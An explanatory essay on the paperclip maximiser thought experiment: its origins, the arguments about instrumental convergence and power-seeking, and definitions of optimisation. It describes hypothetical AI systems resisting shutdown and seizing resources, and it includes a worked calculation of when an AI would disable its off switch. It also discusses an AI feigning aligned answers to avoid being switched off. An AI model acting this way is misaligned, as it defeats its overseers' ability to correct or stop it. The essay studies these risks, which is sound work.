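# The paperclip maximiser: optimisation, intelligence and the missing stop condition

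## What is the paperclip maximiser, and where did it come from?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about a very capable AI whose sole final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both put the idea into writing in 2003. Yudkowsky was a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Writers on AI safety use the example to argue that a machine could destroy humanity without malice or any fault in its reasoning, if it were good enough at pursuing a goal that left out everything people care about.

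In the usual story, a company builds an AI to manage a paperclip factory and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. At first the AI cuts waste and finds cheaper wire, as a good manager would. It then works out that a more intelligent system would make more paperclips, so it improves its own software, and the improved version finds ways of getting money and raw material that never occurred to its owners. If the owners switched it off, there would be fewer paperclips, so it acts to prevent that. It bears nobody any ill will at any stage, but human bodies contain atoms that could go into paperclips, so it uses those too. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then a growing part of space, into paperclips and the factories that make them.

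### Bostrom's 2003 paper

The best-known early text, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), mentions paperclips only twice, in one sentence each, as part of a survey of how a superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions.

The first sentence appears in a list of such differences, under the point that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom gives two examples there. One is a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or one particular person, and which has no wish to revolt. The other has the sole goal of manufacturing paperclips and would resist any attempt to change that goal, though the passage doesn't describe a catastrophe. Both examples count against the assumption that a clever enough machine would come to want what people want, including freedom.

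The catastrophe comes near the end, where Bostrom asks whether people should hurry or delay the development of superintelligence. He thinks the safest course is to give it philanthropic values, and he considers how its builders might fail to do so. They might build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a paperclip maker that converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He then describes a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that looks attractive today but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. The paperclip maker is therefore a crude example from a range of possible mistakes. Bostrom doesn't say exactly what the team got wrong, and his text doesn't mention a factory owner or a badly worded order.

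Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to the most gifted people at almost everything, and he counts social skills and general wisdom as well as creativity in science. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects. He adds that a general superintelligence could act on its own initiative and make its own plans, so "autonomous agent" describes it better than "tool". Because the definition includes social skills, the paperclip maximiser would understand what its owners meant better than another person could, but it would have no goal that gave it a reason to comply. People easily mistake the story for one about a machine too dim to understand its owners.

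Bostrom offered all this as an illustration. He calls the paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and he has since stressed that he does not expect the paperclip scenario to happen as told. He wanted to show the danger of building superintelligent machines without knowing how to make them safe for people. The object itself hardly matters, but *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started, gives two reasons for choosing paperclips. Nobody is likely to build such an AI, and readers feel less strongly about paperclips than about curing cancer or winning wars.

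### Goals, utility and agents

The argument that later writers built on the example relies on a few terms from decision theory and AI research.

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and the paperclip maximiser's final goal is the existence of paperclips. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only as a means. For example, it collects steel because steel can become paperclips, and it would stop if another material served better. This distinction shapes how *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence, which is roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The definition concerns how well a system finds means to its goal, not whether the goal is worthwhile. Bostrom gives two other examples of goals an AI might have, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for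 ever. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human values. One premise that critics dispute is that a highly intelligent system could have such a trivial goal.

A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. In the simplest version, the number is a count of paperclips, so two million score twice as high as one million. In the short reference entry *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky prefers a function that adds up the seconds each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a year then scores the same as twelve that last a month each. An AI with this function has reason to protect the paperclips it has and make more.

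No system can be sure what its actions will lead to, so it needs a way to compare gambles. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose utility is the number of paperclips. Running the factory as usual yields one million paperclips for certain, an expected utility of one million. A riskier plan has a one-in-ten chance of yielding a billion and otherwise yields none, so its expected utility is 0.1 × 1,000,000,000, or 100 million.

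A *maximiser* always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Here that is the risky plan, even though it has a nine in ten chance of producing no paperclips. This AI never has enough paperclips because the billionth adds as much utility as the first. A maximiser in Yudkowsky's sense does not need unlimited computing power. It may overlook or misjudge good plans, as long as it prefers, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one with the highest expected number of paperclips.

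Finally, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions by their expected results and changes them when circumstances change. If the wire runs out, the paperclip maximiser looks for another supplier, whereas a stamping machine, which is not an agent, keeps running without wire.

### An older example, and a dispute over the origin

The idea that an AI might pursue a harmless goal by ruinous means is older than the paperclip example. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The hypothesis is an unproven statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Many students learned of Minsky's remark from the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

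By then Yudkowsky had already analysed such a case in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a treatise on how to design an AI with benevolent goals. In his "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky does not name Minsky when discussing the scenario. *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, says only that the idea possibly comes from Minsky.

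Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI wants the proof only as a way of serving people, but fails to foresee what its plan would do to them. He thought such mistakes would become rarer as AIs grew more intelligent, since a system able to rebuild the solar system should be able to notice that the inhabitants would object. In the second, the programmers make the proof itself the AI's highest goal. They wanted the proof only as a means to something else, and never "badly enough to kill six billion people to get it", but that limit is lost when they give the AI the task without its purpose. He thought that doing this outright would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", yet he found milder versions of the same proposal common among people who worried about controlling AI.

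The paperclip story has the same structure as this second case, in which the destruction happens on the way to a proof. The difference is that the task ends once the proof is found, while there is always another paperclip to make. This matters for any discussion of telling the machine to stop.

It is less clear who first chose paperclips. The earliest known public mention is in a message Yudkowsky posted on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He described hostile AIs as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and added that such a goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral make-up. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August that year, and it was on his website within days.

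That gives Yudkowsky a lead of almost five months, but it is weak evidence that he had the idea first, because scholars usually write conference papers well before they present them. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper, on other matters, and credits nobody for the paperclips. In the podcast conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky said of the idea's origin, "As far as I know, it's me." He believes that he wrote a still earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered 200 dollars to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so.

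Reference pages have credited the example to different sources over the years. The LessWrong Wiki text credited Bostrom. According to the edit history on the Alignment Forum, later editors first credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. Yudkowsky wrote the earliest surviving phrase, and Bostrom wrote the earliest surviving account of a planet turned into paperclip factories. They may have arrived at the example separately, or one may have heard it from the other in an unrecorded conversation.

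### Two lessons and a new name

Most people know the later version of the example, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described an AI that manages production in a factory, is given the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips, and converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. He also considered AIs with more modest paperclip goals. The 2003 version had no factory and did not plainly state that someone gives the AI this goal.

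Journalists retold the story in much the same way. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, credited it to Bostrom and summed up the plot as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." She was accurate enough about his purpose, which was to replace the film plot in which villains program software to conquer the world. But she also described the danger as an agent that "lacks common sense", which fits poorly with the 2003 definition of a superintelligence as surpassing people in general wisdom. The maximiser instead lacks any concern for the things that common sense takes for granted.

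This version of the story shows how people may specify the wrong goal. The owners wanted a profitable supply of paperclips but asked for as many as possible, and the AI pursued what they asked for. Researchers call this a failure of *outer alignment*. It can happen with serious goals too. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes an AI told to eliminate cancer, which it could do at once by vaporising every human. Another AI is told to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and rearranges people's faces.

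Yudkowsky says he had a different lesson in mind. Developers may choose a sensible goal and train an AI towards it, but the training may still produce a goal that nobody specified, a failure of *inner alignment*. Evolution offers a rough comparison. It selected human beings for leaving descendants, and it produced creatures who enjoy sex and invented contraception. In a Twitter post of December 2018, Yudkowsky described the original idea as a complete failure to align a superintelligence, which leaves it with a utility function that looks "randomly-rolled" from a human point of view. The most efficient way to score highly on that function, per gram of matter, happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped something like a paperclip. In this version nobody asked for paperclips, and the AI does not make office supplies. Some writers now say "squiggle maximiser" for this reason, and editors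 at the Alignment Forum have renamed their entry to match, noting that many people had misread the original.

"Misread" seems too strong. The people who took the story to be about a badly chosen goal were working from Bostrom's 2014 version, and his 2003 remark about a mistake in designing the goal system also suggests that reading. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 mentions paperclips, not squiggles, and the passage people quote from it doesn't explain how the AI got its goal. He may well remember correctly what he meant, but the texts found so far don't confirm it. Several forum users also objected to the new name, on the grounds that the two stories illustrate different failures and are both useful.

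The remedies differ as well. If the problem is what the owners asked for, they could in principle ask for something better, such as a fixed number of paperclips by Friday. If training has given the AI some other goal, it will pursue that goal however well the owners word their request.

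## How does the argument run, step by step?

The argument from paperclips to catastrophe is the same whether the owners chose the goal badly or training produced it by accident. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A very capable AI could have making paperclips as its only final goal.
2. More resources, continued operation and an unchanged goal would each lead to more paperclips.
3. The AI could obtain these things even if people resisted.
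4. Nothing in its goal counts against the harm to people.
5. So the AI takes what people need in order to live.

Premise 1 states a possibility. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, and some philosophers reject it. Bostrom adds in a note that he means only that such combinations are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

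Premise 2 is close to certain for an AI that counts only paperclips, though it needs the word "usually" because there are exceptions. If a rival credibly offered a billion paperclips in return for the AI's deletion, the AI might do best to accept. People who worry about AI in general need a broader premise, that AIs with most other goals would also have reason to seek resources and survival. Most of the dispute is about this broader premise, which is a claim about probability.

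Premise 3 is also a matter of probability. It depends on how capable the AI is, what defences people have and whether other AIs stand in the way. The AI acts on its own estimate of these things, so an overconfident AI might attack people and lose.

Premise 4 is assumed to be true in the thought experiment, but for an AI that somebody might build, it is a prediction about what goals training will produce.

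If the premises state only possibilities, the conclusion is only that a catastrophe could happen. Anyone who thinks it likely has to defend a probability at each step. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the argument this way, as a series of forecasts for 2070. The first forecasts are that by then it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The next is that it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use. The remaining forecasts are that some agents with wrong goals will seek power over people, that this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control, and that this loss would be a catastrophe. None of these forecasts depends on an AI having a goal as odd as making paperclips.

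### The off switch

A small calculation shows how the premises work together. Suppose the AI plans to make one million paperclips, and estimates a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off before it starts. It could disable the switch first, using effort that could have made 1,000 paperclips.

| Option | Calculation | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 × 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
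| Disable it, with certain success | 1,000,000 − 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Disable it, with a 20% chance of a failure that ends production | 0.8 × 999,000 | 799,200 |

An AI that is sure of success disables the switch. With a 20% chance of a failure that ends production, the same AI leaves the switch alone. The break-even failure rate *f* is the one at which both choices have the same expected result:

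(1 − f) × 999,000 = 900,000, so f ≈ 0.099, or about 9.9%

The AI tries to disable the switch if the attempt has a 9% chance of failing, but not if the chance is 10%. The threshold is close to the 10% chance of shutdown because disabling the switch takes so few resources. In effect, the AI acts if its attempt is less likely to fail than its owners are to switch it off.

The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3. Two AIs with the same goal can behave in opposite ways because one has a better chance of prevailing against its owners. Good behaviour is also poor evidence of a good goal. Bostrom's example is an AI that calculates digits of pi. It may cooperate as long as cooperation yields more digits, but if it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

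The result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If nobody notices the failure, the AI carries on with the usual 10% risk of shutdown. Trying with a 20% failure rate is then worth 979,020 paperclips, and trying remains worthwhile until the failure rate passes about 99%. Owners who can detect and respond to tampering change the calculation far more than owners who only make tampering difficult.

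Premise 4 matters too. If the AI's utility function deducted 100,000 points for overriding its owners, disabling the switch with certain success would score 899,000, so the AI would leave it alone. But a fixed deduction protects people only while the number of paperclips at stake is modest. With ten billion at stake, the same 10% risk of shutdown lowers the expected score by a billion, and a deduction of 100,000 is too small to stop the AI from disabling the switch.

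### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave an early general argument that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system that pursues goals will tend to model and improve its own workings. As it improves, it will tend to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function. Omohundro argued that almost all such systems would protect that function from modification, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

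Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 under the name *instrumental convergence*. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, whatever else they want, not because they feel an urge to file them. His own list has five items: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

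Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal is in one sense more basic than survival. Software can copy itself, so an AI may lose nothing if one copy disappears, provided another copy with the same goal carries on. But if an AI starts to value staples, it will make fewer paperclips from then on, however long it survives. He allows exceptions, since an AI might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners who can inspect them, or drop part of a goal that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify storing it.

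Bostrom spends longest on resources, arguing that even an AI without rivals could have reason to keep acquiring them, though people might naturally expect it to settle for a modest supply. As technology improves, resources take less effort to obtain. Once an AI can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch could let it gradually colonise much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to build computers for planning and defences for what it valued. But Bostrom says the argument is weaker for an AI without efficient ways to gather and use resources, which may find expansion a waste, and for one that starts late, which may find that others have already taken everything.

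Some philosophers question the reasoning behind the list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, contends that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Both raise serious questions about rational agents in general, but they do little to weaken the argument about the paperclip maximiser as defined. It ranks actions by expected paperclips, so it has a definite measure of what promotes its goal. It also decides whether to change that goal while it still has it, and the change usually scores badly by that measure.

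### From useful to worth pursuing

Bostrom says that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help him with many of his projects, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail.

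David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even if many agents pursue power, they may not pursue enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Most people want money and work for a salary to get it, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would accept permanently disempowering humanity to reach their goals, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for a weaker claim.

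One parody makes a similar point, that by the same logic anyone who wants to bake an apple pie must first become dictator of the universe. The parody is funny because conquest would obviously take more effort than the pie is worth. Commercial AI also faces costs, and the owner of a real paperclip factory wants profit, which flooding the market would destroy.

The parody works well against the idea that every goal leads to conquest, but it is weaker against the paperclip maximiser. The baker wants one pie, cares about other things and would lose far more by attempting conquest than the pie is worth. The maximiser can always use more steel and cares only about paperclips. A drawback deters it only if it means fewer paperclips in the end, so if it has an easy and reliable way to take control, it has no reason to hold back. A company could build such a system unintentionally by asking for as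 much profit or as many clicks as possible without saying which harms should count against them.

Thorstad's bank example does not count against the maximiser, for the same reason. He refrains from robbery because he has other values, and the maximiser is defined as having none. In his earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he accepts that an AI with no concern for humanity would treat people badly, and compares its attitude to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He disputes the broader claim that AIs with a wide variety of goals would do the same, including those that care about people to some extent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept part of this criticism. They note that a state may seek power without obliterating its rivals, perhaps because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

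It is harder to say whether real AIs would give people enough weight. Thorstad expects some mismatch between what developers want and what they get, but he sees little evidence that it will be extreme. Language models already understand a lot about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said that its aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

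This answer counts against the idea that an AI would take such an order literally because it misunderstood what people meant. But it is weak evidence about the AI's motives, because a paperclip maximiser with a superhuman grasp of people could give the same answer. It would have good reason to do so if an honest answer might lead its owners to switch it off.

### What the power-seeking theorems show

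Several researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They use a standard model from AI research called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In Thorstad's notation, the power an agent has in state *s* is:

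Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards if it always acted optimally, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between zero and one. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because power concerns only what the agent can do next. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches one.

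Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places. Each of the three end states has a different reward, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. If every way of assigning the rewards is equally likely, shutdown is best in one third of cases and the room is best in two thirds. The theorems extend this counting to much larger networks of states. When one choice offers equivalents of all the options another choice offers, plus further options, most ways of assigning the rewards favour the choice with more options. Since designers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, most reward functions favour avoiding it.

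Thorstad accepts the mathematics but raises three objections to using it in an argument for catastrophe.

He first points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. In their sense of the word, an agent that wanted to save the whales would have power if it were in a good position to save them.

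He next objects that a trick can reverse the result. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this works, and designers have an easy safeguard, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off. If the agent would see that, the number of states is also weak evidence of how it would regard shutdown.

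He also argues that most possible reward functions tell us little about the likely ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up as a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to rearrange his values for the worse, but doesn't make him more dangerous. Likewise, developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

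These objections succeed against anyone who treats the theorems as a forecast, but Turner and colleagues did not present them as one. They made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, and they left it to later work to extend the theory from perfect agents to trained ones. The paperclip story also doesn't rely on counting goals, because the maximiser's goal is known. The maximiser would make no paperclips in Dreamland or when switched off, so it has reason to avoid both.

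An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, fits the paperclip case better. They imagine a universe divided into regions, and an AI that can move resources between them. If the AI doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses up, unless it has a better plan. Thorstad replies that this is unsurprising, and that designers could make the AI give a high weight to the region where people live. The argument then depends on premise 4, because his reply assumes that designers can reliably make an AI care about that region.

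### What would an AI with random goals do?

The philosophers Gallow and Christian Tarsney approach the general claim in another way. They suppose that nobody knows what a superintelligent AI wants, treat its goals as a random draw, and ask what it would probably do. They reach noticeably different conclusions.

Gallow assigns each possible course of history a random score for how well it satisfies the AI's desires, independently of the others. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, the AI is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds that the AI is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. The AI might even be biased against making itself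 more intelligent, because it can't predict what it would choose afterwards.

His case against a survival bias uses Russian roulette. At each turn, the AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it survives. Far more plans begin by playing than by taking the safe option, so an AI with random desires will probably play. The example is sound, but it depends on an odd set-up in which staying safe ends the AI's choices, as death ordinarily would.

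A more general reply is that Gallow's even odds apply to whole plans, so they do not rule out convergence on first steps. In another of his examples, a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when the AI takes one. With five prizes, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. Yet four of the five plans that end in a prize begin by waiting, so waiting is the likely first step. Gallow draws this conclusion himself, as part of the bias towards more choices. Defenders of instrumental convergence can likewise say that most good plans might begin with acquiring money or technology, even if no single plan that does so is likely. Gallow would answer, fairly, that this depends on the decision the AI faces.

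Gallow's way of drawing goals at random also suits some goals badly. An AI that values a world with a million paperclips will value a world with a million and one almost equally. Under Gallow's assumption, the value it places on the first world gives no information about the value it places on the second. A random draw would therefore hardly ever produce a paperclip maximiser, or any agent with a simple, consistent aim.

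Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best recent defence of convergence, though it is only partial. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of final outcomes with a probability for each. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility but assumes almost nothing about what it values.

Suppose one position offers every lottery that a second position offers, plus some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position, as the paperclip maximiser does when it disables the off switch. Survival fits this pattern because a surviving agent could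 get roughly the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing, and can usually do much else.

Gallow had warned that such results might be trivial. If power means useful abilities with no drawbacks, then it is worth having, but so is anything else that is useful and has no drawbacks. Tarsney replies that his agents will accept drawbacks and risks to gain power, so we learn something about their behaviour from the result. He concedes that real choices rarely fit his definitions neatly, because most of them open some options and close others.

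He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Which of two positions is more powerful can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can be certain of avoiding the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

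The gap matters less when an agent could gain almost complete control. An agent with that much control can get nearly anything it might want, so most maximisers would want it unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks we could infer much less from convergence about AIs in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power is risky.

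Power does not always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it. A paperclip maximiser and its owners, however, want to use the same atoms for incompatible things. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones. But he notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

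## How does an optimisation process differ from intelligence, and what does recursion add?

The argument depends on the AI being capable enough to prevail over people, and its defenders describe that capability in two ways. Bostrom stipulates that the AI is a superintelligence. The Alignment Forum entry on the squiggle maximiser defines intelligence as "optimization power", meaning the ability to maximise a utility function, and then calls the AI "simply an optimization process". Someone reading only the second description might picture something far simpler than a mind, such as a river wearing down its bed.

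Whether the story concerns optimisation without intelligence depends on what the two words mean, and neither has a settled meaning. Researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, according to *Defining optimization*, a research page on the theory of agents, though they tend to think they know one when they see it. Intelligence, by contrast, has too many definitions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, once collected 71 of them, according to Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. The main proposals are easier to compare if we apply them to the same four things: natural selection, a thermostat, a chess program and a bottle cap.

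### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits. Rank all the possible outcomes from the point of view of the process. Count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and compare that number with the total:

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the result)

Suppose a piece of wire could end up in any of 1,024 equally likely shapes, and only one of them holds paper well. A machine that reliably produces that shape exerts 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If four shapes held paper equally well, the figure would be 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability of success by chance, so 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million.

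This measure doesn't require a mind, and Yudkowsky chose the word "process" partly to cover natural selection. Shuffling atoms at random would almost never produce a rabbit, so natural selection scores very highly. A chess program also scores well within chess. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, whose opponent could predict its victory much more easily than its moves. A thermostat that keeps a room in one of 16 equally likely temperature bands exerts 4 bits of optimisation.

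A bottle cap appears to do a lot of optimisation, because it keeps water molecules in a few of the vast number of places they could be. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that we should credit a thing with preferences only if doing so helps us predict what it will do and no simpler explanation works as well. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to add that it wants to. This test excludes the cap and arguably the thermostat, since "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" describes everything it does. But the result depends on who applies the test. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human beings as mere machinery, without referring to their goals.

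Another problem is that the number of bits depends only on the result, not on how the process reached it. One commenter on the first essay pointed out that the "best" optimiser would then usually be an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth, which also helps people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits were not intelligence. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a process is more intelligent if it uses fewer resources and succeeds at more kinds of task. By that standard, natural selection is unintelligent because it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, while Deep Blue is efficient only at chess.

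It isn't obvious how to put efficiency into the formula. Richard Kennaway, replying to MinibearRex's 2012 repost of the essay, suggested counting bits per second, then noticed that this would make a desk calculator sped up a billionfold a billion times better. Every version of the measure also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) compares several measures using a default distribution, which can represent what we expect to happen if the agent does nothing. A different default gives a different number of bits for the same achievement. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate the measure exactly outside small, formal problems.

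Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took a different approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a weighted sum:

intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. The sum covers every computable environment, and no program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an exact score.

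A chess program scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure because most environments don't involve chess, and a thermostat scores even lower. The measure hardly applies to natural selection, which isn't a single agent that receives observations and rewards. It also assumes that an agent is trying to collect the rewards its environment offers. A paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so it might ignore most of those rewards and get a low score, however capable it was.

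### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, wanted a better definition of an optimiser because developers might train a system without realising that it had started to pursue an objective of its own. He wanted a way to tell from the code, before anyone ran it. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) criticises the idea that a system optimises something if there would be much less of that thing without the system. A bottle cap fits this definition, because there would be less water in the bottle without it, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody else designed to keep the water in. Filan's liver is a harder case, because it is complicated and has no short mechanical description. Without it he would be dead and would earn nothing, yet it would be absurd to say that his liver is maximising his bank balance.

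The same definition also leaves out some real optimisers, as Filan noted in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a paperclip factory has one AI in charge and an identical AI on standby. If somebody removed the first, the second would take over and production would not change. The first AI makes no difference to the number of paperclips, but it is clearly optimising for them.

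In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines optimisation as a property of a whole system, including whatever is acted on, without singling out a part that does the optimising. A system is optimising if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer. Likewise, a building crew, with its materials and plans, will finish a house even if someone knocks down a wall overnight. A satellite is not an optimising system, because if something pushes it into another orbit, it stays there.

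The bottle cap fails Flint's test because a water molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. He thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A tree passes, though it has no mind, because it will grow back even if someone cuts it off at the base.

Applied to the four test cases, the definitions give roughly these results:

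| | Yudkowsky's bits | Efficient across domains? | Legg and Hutter's score | Flint's optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Very many | Many domains, but very wasteful | Hardly applies | Yes, while it moves steadily towards fitter forms |
| Thermostat | A few, if any | One domain | Very low | Yes, together with the heater and room |
| Chess program | Many, within chess | One domain | Low | Yes, together with the board, against weaker players |
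| Bottle cap | None, since a simpler explanation works | No | No better than doing nothing | No |

The entry for natural selection has a qualification because one gene variant sometimes beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A population going through that cycle has no consistent direction of change.

Under each of the definitions, something can optimise without being intelligent, and this is a matter of degree. One reader of Filan's post illustrated the point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. It would stay on despite almost anything people tried, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only until somebody twists it.

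### Why strong optimisation seems to need a model of the world

Flint has a pair of examples similar to the ordinary cap and the superintelligent one. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The robot makes the system more robust in most respects but adds a new weakness, because a tiny change to its code could break the robot or make it carry the ball to the top.

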